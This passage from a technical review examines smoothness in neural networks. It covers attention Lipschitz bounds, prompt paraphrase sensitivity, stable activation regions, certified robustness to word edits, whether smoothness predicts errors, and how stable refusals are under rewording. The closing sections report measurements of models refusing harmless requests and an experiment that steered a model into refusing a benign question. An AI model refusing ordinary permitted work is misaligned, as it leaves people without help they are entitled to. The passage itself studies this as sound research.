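Attention is most sensitive when it is split equally between two tokens, because a small change in the scores then moves a lot of weight. In the three-token example with R = 10, this bound gives about 134, twice the true slope. In the worst case, it grows faster with input length than the bound of Castin and colleagues. But it was tighter than earlier bounds in every layer of a large vision transformer that splits each photograph into 196 patches.

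Yudin and colleagues turned the formula into a training penalty called JaSMin. One version penalizes the limit on s for the most sensitive token in each part of the attention mechanism, which pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread. A milder version penalizes the ratio between this limit and a similar quantity for lower-ranked weights. They tested both on CIFAR-100 images, with attacks that could change every pixel by a small fraction of its range:

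| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD (up to 4/255) | Under AutoAttack (up to 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| JaSMin, penalty on the limit | 88.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, penalty on the ratio | 91.1% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

The Jacobian norm of almost the whole network, measured at each test image, also fell considerably. A rival method that penalizes the weight matrices barely changed the average norm. The networks were still easy to fool, and on a second dataset, JaSMin slightly lowered accuracy under a weaker attack. All the experiments used images. The ratio version cannot be applied directly to models that generate text, because each token in them attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which leaves the first few with too few tokens to attend to.

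A bound on one attention layer also doesn't bound the whole model. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) bounds the whole model by multiplying the constants of successive layers and adding constants wherever two outputs are summed. A standard transformer adds each block's output to the block's input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double the bound. After 24 such blocks, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

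### Paraphrases inside the model

Another approach starts with real rewordings and measures how far apart they are inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, take the activation h at the last token of a prompt, after some layer, and treat the log-probability of a particular next token y as a function of h. For two prompts with the same meaning, a first-order expansion gives

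|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≲ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The left side is the change in log-probability, and the right side is the gradient norm at one prompt times the distance between the two activations.

They tested 11 models with about 100 million to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They drew 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put each question into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question". They also took 500 open-ended instructions from a fifth dataset.

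In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between activations for equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient norm fell, but the product of the two still rose across layers, as it did in every model. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, ResNet-101, in which activations for images of the same class drew closer through most of the network. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

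The comparison is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled every vector in the image classifier to length 1 before measuring distances, but they evidently did not do so for the language model, where distances reach 70, since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Activations in language models generally get longer from layer to layer. Two vectors at an angle of 30 degrees are 0.52 apart if their length is 1 and 52 apart if it is 100. Some of the apparent spreading may therefore come from the vectors getting longer.

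The expected next token also differs between templates. Some end with "Answer:", which a letter should follow, while others end with the text of the last option, after which a line break would be as natural as a letter. A model that handled both perfectly would still need different activations at the last position. This may also help explain their finding that in 9 of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

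The output may change much less than even a correct upper bound allows, because the first-order change equals the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the activation's movement. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, so the change could be 50 times smaller than the bound.

The expression can also be too small because, like the first-order estimate of boundary distance, it uses the gradient at a single point. A true bound would use the steepest gradient between the two activations, which may well be steeper when the paraphrases are far apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors.

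They also tested for causation by overwriting one prompt's activation at a chosen layer with that of its paraphrase, then letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the intervention, equivalent to a factor of 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three-quarters.

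Some of this decline is built into the method, since overwriting the final activation would make the predictions identical. The remaining differences are more informative. If the researchers had replaced the activations at every token position, the rest of the computation would have been the same for both prompts, and the difference would have been zero. The remaining differences must therefore come from the positions they did not replace. Later attention layers also use those positions, but the inequality does not include them.

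Liu and Chu also compared their bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of sensitivity to wording. PromptSensiScore is the share of template pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, averaged over questions. If a model answers a question correctly with 6 of 12 templates, 36 of the 66 pairs differ in correctness, so the score for that question is 0.55, the highest possible with 12 templates. A model that is always wrong scores 0.

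Within each family, models with a higher average bound tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. But each family has only two or three models, and comparing models does not show whether a given model's answers change most often on the prompts with the highest bounds.

In most cases, typing errors moved the activations furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. A typing error usually affects a reader's understanding less than a different word does, so these distances seem to follow the tokens more closely than the meaning. A simpler way to measure smoothness by meaning is to ignore the activations and record neighborhood agreement across a set of paraphrases, as researchers do when they test refusals. The result then depends on who wrote the paraphrases and how much they differ.

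### Stable regions with sharp borders

There is direct evidence that language models respond unevenly between two prompts. In 2024, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. They recorded this vector after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts, to get A and B. They then ran the first prompt repeatedly, replacing A with blends that moved towards B in small steps, and measured the change in the model's final vector F:

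d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖, for α from 0 to 1

For clearly different prompts, the output hardly changed at first on the way from A to B, jumped somewhere near the middle, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues called the flat parts stable regions. If the response were even, going a tenth of the way would produce a tenth of the total change.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly along each path. Jumps appeared during training and became sharper as it continued, and they were sharper in larger models. A path typically crossed a single border, although hundreds or thousands of the network's gates switched along the way. Stable regions are therefore much larger than the cells within which every gate keeps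 the same state.

The regions may correspond to the last token of the passage, a simpler explanation that fits Janiak and colleagues' data at least as well as their suggestion that the regions correspond to meaning. In Qwen2 0.5B, the pairs with the most even response consistently ended in the same token, even when the passages had nothing else in common. For example, one pair was a fragment of a Bible verse ending in "when the" and a fragment of prose ending in "in the". The pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the vector at the last position probably still reflects mainly the token at that position.

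An even response also does not prove that two prompts share a region. The curves show change only as a fraction of the total, so they do not show how large the total change was. In addition, any smooth function looks nearly straight between two points that are close enough together.

Later work supports the existence of these flat areas. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that they were more pronounced around activations produced by real text than around artificial activations with similar statistics. *Activation plateaus* (2025) looked for the parts of the network where the flat areas arise.

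In the most detailed follow-up, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues studied Llama 3 and 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations around a circle centered on the origin, which keeps the vector's length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed at each angle. Real activations lay in basins where the output changed slowly. Between two real activations there was usually a barrier where it changed faster, whereas two artificial activations tended to share one basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair between 94% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model.

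The slope at the activation itself did not separate real activations from artificial ones. The differences these experiments found appear some distance away from the activation, so a smoothness map of a language model made only of Jacobian norms could miss them.

Finlayson and colleagues also looked at refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and used the result as a refusal direction. Along this direction, many tokens of a response had two basins nearby, one containing activations from compliant answers and the other containing activations from refusals. When the researchers pushed just the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused. This illustration used a few prompts, so it doesn't show how close ordinary requests come to the border between the basins.

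The experiment on switching languages used more data. Each activation from 10,000 tokens of English web text was pushed towards Chinese, and the next token was checked. With the best fixed push, 8.2% of the next tokens were still not Chinese. Adjusting each push to land at the bottom of the neighboring basin reduced this to 6.6%. Knowing where the basins are therefore helps to predict what the model will do, though the fixed push already produced most of the effect.

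Janiak and colleagues saw similar flat areas in several other model families but not in Gemma, Google's open model. In June 2026, *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* reported flat areas in six models, including Gemma 2 9B, so the exception may not apply to the whole family. It also found that activations are less robust along directions that represent a single feature than along mixtures of two, so the size of a flat area depends on the direction.

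Closeness between activations may also mean different things in different models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divided the activations of two models into clusters and found that Gemma 2 2B's mostly grouped by token, while Llama 3.1 8B's grouped more by meaning. Also, almost none of the blended activations in these experiments come from actual text. A border between two prompts does separate them, but users may never send a prompt whose activations land near it.

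### Certifying a number of changed words

Counting edits measures the distance between texts without using embeddings or activations. For texts of equal length, the distance is the number of positions at which their words differ. A certified radius of 2 then means that changing up to two words cannot alter the model's decision. Randomized smoothing can use this distance if it replaces random words instead of adding Gaussian noise.

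In *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies, keeping a random selection of words in each and replacing the rest with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group. Finally, the model classifies the remaining copies, and the method outputs the majority label.

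The certificate depends on how often a copy would retain a word that an attacker had changed. If the text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and the attacker changes d, then the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Copies that keep none of the changed words should be classified as before, so the attack can alter the probability of any answer by at most Δ. Wang and colleagues multiply this by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how stable the model's answers are under changes that preserve meaning. With two classes, the decision is safe as long as p − γΔ stays above one half, where p is the majority's share of the votes.

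Suppose a text has 10 words, each copy keeps 3, and 95% of the copies get the same answer:

| Words changed | Δ | p − Δ (γ = 1) | p − Δ/2 (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

The certified radius is one word if γ is 1 and four words if γ is 0.5. A γ of 1 covers the worst case. A smaller γ assumes that some copies keep their answer even when they contain a changed word, and an attacker would look for words that break this assumption.

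Wang and colleagues tested the method with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for short movie reviews (SST-2), 3.51 for news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and 1.16 for school mathematics problems (GSM8K). An earlier method that masks words instead of replacing them gave averages of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 words, in the same order. The radii varied widely between inputs. For the reviews and the mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about as large as the average.

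These are probably not guarantees in the strict sense. The proof assumes that if a copy keeps none of the changed words, it is identical to the copy made from the original text. That is true if a blank replaces each removed word, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the synonyms will differ too. The attacker's edits could also change which group of copies is the largest, and the bound doesn't account for this.

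The radius applies to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could make the language model select different words as important, so a single edit might become several in the shortened text.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would treat all words alike. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word, so a classifier with a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence must give the second the same label. Changing one number in a mathematics problem usually changes the correct answer. A model that solved the original problem and provably gives the same answer after any one-word change would then get the new problem wrong.

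## Are models less accurate where they are less smooth?

Among models trained for the same task, the smoother ones tend to be more accurate. Within one model, errors also tend to be larger at inputs where the model is less smooth, at least in the image tasks that researchers have tested. But a model can be very smooth at an input and still be badly wrong there. It is also unclear how much measuring smoothness improves error prediction over using the model's own confidence, which is easier to compute.

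### What can be proved

Let f be the model and, in this section, let g be the truth, the function that gives the correct output for every input. Suppose we know the model's error at a training point x₀ and want to limit its error at a new input x. The difference f − g is itself a function, with its own Lipschitz constant L(f − g) over a region containing both points. It follows that

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₀) − g(x₀)‖ + L(f − g) · ‖x − x₀‖

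The error at the new input x is at most the error at the nearest training point plus the most the error can grow between them, which is the constant times the distance. If the error at the training point is 0.05, the constant is 0.2 and the distance is 1.5, the error at x is at most 0.05 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.35.

The constant in this bound describes the error, not the model f, and the smoothness of f alone cannot limit the error. A model that always outputs 0 is perfectly smooth and usually wrong. If the truth is 50x, the model 50x + 0.05 is very steep but always off by exactly 0.05, while the slightly smoother model 49x has an error of |x|, which grows with distance from zero.

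We can infer something about a model's errors from its local Lipschitz constant if we also know how fast the correct output can change. Suppose the correct output never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, but the model's local Lipschitz constant is 10. Then the model's outputs at some two nearby inputs differ by about 10 times the distance between them, while the correct outputs differ by at most that distance. The model's errors at the two inputs must therefore differ by at least about 9 times the distance, so one of the errors must be at least about 4.5 times the distance. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the model is off by at least about 0.45 at one of them. A model that changes faster than the correct output must be wrong somewhere nearby, but the error may be small if the two inputs are very close together.

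This reasoning suits regression better than classification. The correct label jumps at the border between two classes, so the true labeling function has no finite Lipschitz constant there.

### A trusted domain for robots

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the error bound to decide where a robot can rely on a learned model of its own motion. The model predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the control command. Within a chosen region, let e be the largest training error and b the greatest distance from any point to the nearest training point. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

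ε = L(f − g) · b + e

In their one-dimensional illustration, the constant is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, which gives a limit of about 0.186.

Nobody can compute L(f − g) directly, because the true motion is known only where someone has measured it. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from extra measurements with a variant of CLEVER that uses the slope of the error between random pairs of points instead of gradients. They then add a safety allowance large enough for the estimate to exceed the true constant with 97.5% probability. The method needs three such constants, so the guarantee holds with a probability of about 93%. These probabilities apply only in the limit of very large batches, and the tests of CLEVER showed that this kind of estimate can be too low.

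The "trusted domain" is a union of balls of radius r around the training points, excluding those where the model's error is unusually large. The procedure increases r until it exceeds ε, the limit on the model's error. This is possible only if L(f − g) is below 1, because otherwise the error limit can grow as fast as the radius. If L(f − g) is 0.2 and the largest training error is 0.05, any radius above 0.05 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.0625 is enough. If the predicted state is then within r − ε of a training point, the true state must be inside the domain, because the predicted and true states differ by at most ε.

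A planner searches for a path that stays inside this domain, and the robot corrects its course at every step. In simulations, Knuth and colleagues compared this planner with an ordinary one that used the same kind of learned model without these checks. The table shows the robot's largest distance from the planned path, averaged over many runs, with the worst run in brackets.

| Simulated system | Trusted-domain planner | Ordinary planner |
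|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.099 (0.199) | 8.7 (15.2) |
| Drone | 0.003 (0.008) | 10.6 (153) |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.090 (1.27) |

No run of the first two systems exceeded the guaranteed limits, which were 0.215 and 0.134 respectively. The corrections mattered as much as the trusted domain did. Without the corrections, the two-dimensional system strayed by an average of 12.8 with the trusted-domain planner and 10.4 with the ordinary planner.

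The method uses the same constant throughout the domain, so it separates trusted inputs from untrusted ones by their distance from the training data, not by local smoothness. It also needs dense data. The drone's model had 9 million training points, but in 12 dimensions that is equivalent to a grid with fewer than four points along each axis. For a photograph made up of more than 100,000 numbers, the nearest training image would usually be too far away to give a useful bound.

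### Adding up sensitivity over regions

Other bounds limit the average error on new inputs instead of the error at one input. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, divide the input space into regions. Suppose region i contains nᵢ of the n training examples, and let εᵢ be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other point in that region. They prove that, with high probability,

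true error ≤ training error + Σ (nᵢ/n) εᵢ + an allowance for chance

The main experiment uses a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Earlier bounds of this kind used only the worst region, so a single region with both right and wrong answers made them useless. A second version of the new bound replaces the largest difference in each region with the average difference.

Than and colleagues computed both versions of the bound for 20 ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 regions. The worst-case version gave values between 1.33 and 1.53, which are uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Each region held about 128 training images on average, and one wrong answer among right ones makes εᵢ equal to 1. The average version gave valid but loose bounds between 0.55 and 0.92, while the true error rates were between 0.16 and 0.30.

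The average version had a correlation of −0.98 with accuracy across the 20 models. This is weaker evidence for the value of local smoothness than it seems, because calculating the sensitivity term requires labels. If a share q of the training images in a region and a share p of the new images are misclassified, the loss differs within a share p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) of the pairs of one training image and one new image. For a model with no training errors, this share is p, the error rate on new images.

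The regions may also have contributed very little. For the classifier ResNet18, the reported figures imply error rates of 0.212 on training images and 0.310 on new ones. Putting these overall rates into the formula, without any regions, gives 0.603 for the training error plus the sensitivity term, almost the same as the 0.602 that Than and colleagues report.

An earlier bound by Hou and colleagues, which Than and colleagues restate, uses local Lipschitz constants, weighting each region's constant by its number of training examples. The bound works well only if the regions are small, but smaller regions increase its √(K/n) term, where K is the number of regions. In ten dimensions, halving the regions' width multiplies K by 1,024. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, derives another bound with local constants, but warns that a network with an extremely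 small Lipschitz constant is nearly a constant function and tends to fit the data poorly.

Like the average-slope bounds in the first section, these all concern new inputs from the same source as the training data. They can help explain why a model does well overall, but they don't identify the inputs it gets wrong.

### Are smoother models more accurate?

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of simple, fully connected networks on four image datasets and compared those that fitted their training data almost perfectly. Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm at the test images had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. For example, training on correct labels instead of random ones reduced both the norm and the gap. A second measure, the number of times a path near the data crossed from one of the network's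 linear cells to another, did not generally track the gap, because larger networks have more cells whether or not they generalize well.

*Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses neighborhood agreement to predict a model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The method makes ten altered copies of each test input, measures how much the model's predictions on them agree, and averages that agreement over the test set. It needs neither labels nor access to the model's weights.

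They applied it to 3,222 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The tasks were image classification, predicting the star rating of a product review, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a typical test, a model trained to rate reviews of one type of product was tested on reviews of another.

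ATC, the method used for comparison, chooses a confidence threshold using labeled data from the training domain, then takes the share of new inputs with confidence above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. The table shows how well each method ranked models trained on the same domain, measured by Kendall's τ. A τ of 0.75 means the method puts 87.5% of pairs of models in the right order. Each figure is for the best variant of the method.

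| Task | Type of model | Neighborhood agreement | Confidence (ATC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Convolutional | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Reviews | Convolutional | 0.677 | 0.507 |
| Reviews | RoBERTa (a pretrained language model) | 0.832 | 0.698 |
| Inference | Convolutional | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 0.789 | 0.570 |

Neighborhood agreement did better in every row, but its results depended on how the copies were made. The 0.750 for images comes from RandAugment, which applies a random mix of standard alterations. Erasing patches, or flipping and cropping the image, gave only about 0.2. ATC, however, was better at ranking review models across different architectures, with a τ of 0.67 against 0.59. Measures based only on the size of the weights had correlations close to zero or negative.

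Agreement was also less useful on very unfamiliar text. On inference problems drawn from clinical notes, it reached at most 0.25 for convolutional models and 0.54 for RoBERTa. ATC did worse, with −0.11 and 0.35 respectively.

Label noise may have inflated some of the correlations. Ng and colleagues trained some of the text models on randomly wrong labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies. They report that wrong labels also make a model less smooth, so accuracy and smoothness could move together for that reason alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the image models and the convolutional review models had no added label noise.

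The published version of the study, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* by Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023), covers more than 4,600 models. A later benchmark, *ODP Bench Benchmarking Out of Distribution Performance Prediction* (2025), compared nine ways of predicting accuracy, including ATC and one labeled NI, apparently neighborhood invariance. Most did well when the new images were artificially corrupted versions of familiar ones but generally failed when the images differed in natural ways.

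Average agreement could rank models perfectly by accuracy even if no model were more likely to be wrong on its low-agreement inputs. Suppose model A has low agreement on 10% of inputs and an error rate of 10% on both those inputs and the rest. Model B has low agreement on 30% of inputs and an error rate of 20% on both groups. Model A has higher average agreement and is more accurate, but neither model is wrong more often where its agreement is low.

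### Steepness at individual images

Novak and colleagues also compared the Jacobian norm with the loss at individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones, so a low norm did not guarantee a correct answer.

They used the Jacobian of the class probabilities, which depends partly on confidence. With two classes, let p be the probability of the top class and m the gap between the two raw scores. Then

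‖∇p‖ = p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 when the model is 60% confident and about 0.0001 when it is 99.99% confident. If the raw scores are equally steep at two such inputs, the probabilities are about 2,400 times steeper at the input where the model is 60% confident. The model will therefore usually look very smooth where it is confidently wrong.

Confidence may account for much of the relationship that Novak and colleagues found. They report that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Confidence might also explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Zou and colleagues. Novak and colleagues found that the slope fell sharply near training images, whereas Zou and colleagues found lower slopes for random noise than for photographs. Zou and colleagues measured the slope at an internal layer, where confident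 probabilities can't flatten it, but they also used a different kind of network.

Boundary distance is ambiguous in a similar way. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie closer to the decision boundary on average, but these images probably often have small margins too. If so, the model's scores alone might have identified many of them.

### Reconstructed medical scans

Some of the strongest correlations for individual inputs come from medical imaging. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied AUTOMAP, a network that turns raw MRI scanner data into an image. They added 5% random noise to each input and divided the change in the output by the change in the input, a ratio they call the local Lipschitz value. This value is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant.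 It is probably closer to a typical slope than to the steepest one, because the noise points in a random direction.

The table shows the rank correlation between this value and the reconstruction error, with 5,000 test images for each task.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Brain MRI, same source as the training data | 0.85 |
| Removing noise from brain MRI, with a different network | 0.71 |
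| Reconstructing simulated CT scans, with a different network | 0.77 |
| Knee MRI, with the network trained on brains | 0.44 |

The relationship was much weaker for the knee scans, where a warning would be most useful. Some knee images had low local Lipschitz values but large errors. They were bright and filled the whole frame, unlike the brain images in the training set. Bhutto and colleagues propose sending any scan with a local Lipschitz value above a threshold to a different reconstruction method, but these knee scans would fall below the threshold and be treated as reliable. The researchers used these scans to find a weakness in how they had varied the training images.

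Smoothness may predict error unusually well in this task. Apart from removing noise, AUTOMAP has to learn an inverse Fourier transform, which is linear and so has the same slope for every input. Few other tasks have a true function with this property. If the true function's slope is constant, any variation in the network's slope must come from f − g, which is the quantity in the error bound.

In the same study, the local Lipschitz value told knee scans from brain scans with an AUC of 87.77%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen knee scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen brain scan, so guessing would give 50%. Two standard methods did better. The variance across runs with parts of the network randomly switched off reached 97.43%, and the variance across five separately trained networks reached 95.29%. The AUC of 99.94% reported in the study's abstract is for another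 measurement, the variance of the output across four noisy copies.

The variance across noisy copies may also reflect differences in brightness. The noise added to each scan was proportional to the spread of its raw values. The local Lipschitz value corrects for this by dividing by the size of the input change, but the variance doesn't.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, November 2026) carefully measures a kind of local smoothness in language models, though the link to errors is indirect. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar wrote 155 families of physics problems. Each family contains four versions of a problem that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer, which they confirmed with algebra software. In one family, the problem is to find the kinetic energy of a moving object, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the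 laboratory.

A family counted as sensitive if changing the irrelevant detail cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was sensitive on 70 of 140 families. In the floor-area example, the probability fell by a factor of 2.8, but the model still answered correctly all four times. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with the answer 6.928, an irrelevant quantity of 6.9 cut the probability of the correct answer more than 20,000-fold.

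Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 32 of the same families, and 25 of these were also among Qwen's 70. Mishra and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on the particular combination of model and problem. But if the two models' sensitivities were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of only about 16, so some problems seem to make both models sensitive.

Sensitive problems also tend to be harder. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from Qwen's internal activations whether the model would answer correctly. The predicted chance of a correct answer had a modest correlation of −0.35 with sensitivity, but it doesn't measure Qwen's actual errors.

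A second probe predicted sensitivity from the model's activations before it began to answer. Its AUC was 0.760, against 0.727 for a classifier based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. The probe trained to predict correctness predicted sensitivity about as well, with an AUC of 0.766. On areas of physics missing from its training data, the sensitivity probe had an AUC of 0.750, but this was not significantly different from chance in a permutation test.

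The measured probability can fall without the model becoming less confident in the physics. Some families restated a quantity in different units, such as 0.2 kW instead of 200 W. All five of these families in the main test counted as sensitive, with very large drops. The researchers scored one fixed wording of the answer, so part of the drop could come from the model shifting probability to another way of writing the same answer.

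### Smoothness against plain confidence

A classifier can be very confident at an input without being smooth there. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at an input where its local Lipschitz constant is also arbitrarily large. In the construction, one class scores A − ns and the other scores 0, where s is the distance moved in a chosen direction. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the classifier is 99.995% confident at the starting point, but the decision boundary is only 0.01 away. The proof does not show how often this happens in trained networks, or whether confidence or smoothness better predicts errors when it does.

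A network's confidence is a better indicator of failure than its reputation suggests. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) cites two independent studies in which the probability of the top class did reasonably well at identifying both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. It also describes well-known failures, in which people construct unfamiliar images that a network classifies with high confidence. A smoothness measure could be valuable if it caught those cases, but it would have to add information that the probabilities don't already provide.

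*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using smoothness to predict a language model's errors. Its method, CCPS, takes the model's final activation for each token of an answer and pushes it, in five steps of increasing size, in the direction that makes that token less probable. CCPS records how the output changes, including how large a push is needed before a different token becomes the most probable. A small classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the answer is correct.

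CCPS was tested on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge. Compared with the strongest earlier method, its AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 6 percentage points higher on average, and the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was about 55% smaller.

This improvement can't be credited to smoothness alone. The classifier also receives the original token probabilities, their entropy and the margin between the top tokens, which are all ordinary measures of confidence. The push also occurs after the last transformer layer, so it passes only through the output layer, which in these models is essentially a linear map from the activation to the token scores. The measurements therefore show how close other tokens were to having the highest score, but not how the rest of the network would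 respond to a change in the question.

A fairer test would compare inputs on which the model is equally confident. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. If 80 of those errors fall among the 500 questions where the model is least smooth, smoothness adds information beyond confidence. If about 50 do, it adds nothing, even if the model is wrong much more often where it is less smooth across the whole test.

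## How stable are refusals when the wording changes slightly?

A model that refuses a request will usually still refuse it after a small change in wording, but some requests and some models are much less stable than others. To measure this, let p(x) be the probability that a model refuses request x, and let the decision boundary be where p(x) equals one half. Rewording a request without changing its meaning should not move it across the boundary, but a change that makes a harmless request harmful should, however small the change in wording.

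Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse one phrasing of a request and answer another by chance. Suppose a model refuses a request 20% of the time however we phrase it. If we try 12 phrasings once each, there is a 93% chance of getting at least one refusal. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for an effect of wording by switching off the randomness (setting the "temperature" to 0) or by asking each phrasing many times.

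### Rewording harmless requests

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied harmless requests that sound risky. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections and generated five variants of each by changing words, tone or the strength of alarming keywords. A variant's sentence embedding had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, and the variant also had to differ enough in its characters and pass an automated safety check. They then gave each model 10,724 prompts at temperature 0 and counted any response with a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't" as a refusal.

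For each refused prompt r, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They compared r with each accepted prompt a:

score(a, r) = 0.4 · token drift + 0.1 · probability shift + 0.5 · perplexity contrast

Token drift is the average difference between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the average difference in how probable the model finds those tokens. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole prompt is to the model, and the contrast is the difference between the two prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If C(r) is the average score over the five accepted prompts, the three metrics are:

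- Confusion Index = the average of C(r) over all refused prompts
- Confusion Rate = the share of refused prompts with C(r) ≥ 0.75
- Confusion Depth = the standard deviation of C(r)

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
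| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but their confusion rates differ 100-fold. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models that refuse equally often can still differ greatly in how consistently they refuse.

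The test had about five prompts for each original request, so a model with 500 refusals could have refused every version of about 93 requests, or only one version each of 500 requests. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases, but only the second model would be responding inconsistently to different wordings of the same request.

### Does the confusion rate measure contradiction?

Much of the 100-fold gap comes from the choice of cutoff. The average scores of Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B differ by 0.067, which is about two standard deviations. If each model's scores follow a normal distribution with the reported average and spread, the confusion rates at different cutoffs would be roughly:

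| Cutoff | Mistral 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 99% | 72% |
| 0.70 | 83% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 5% | Under 0.01% |

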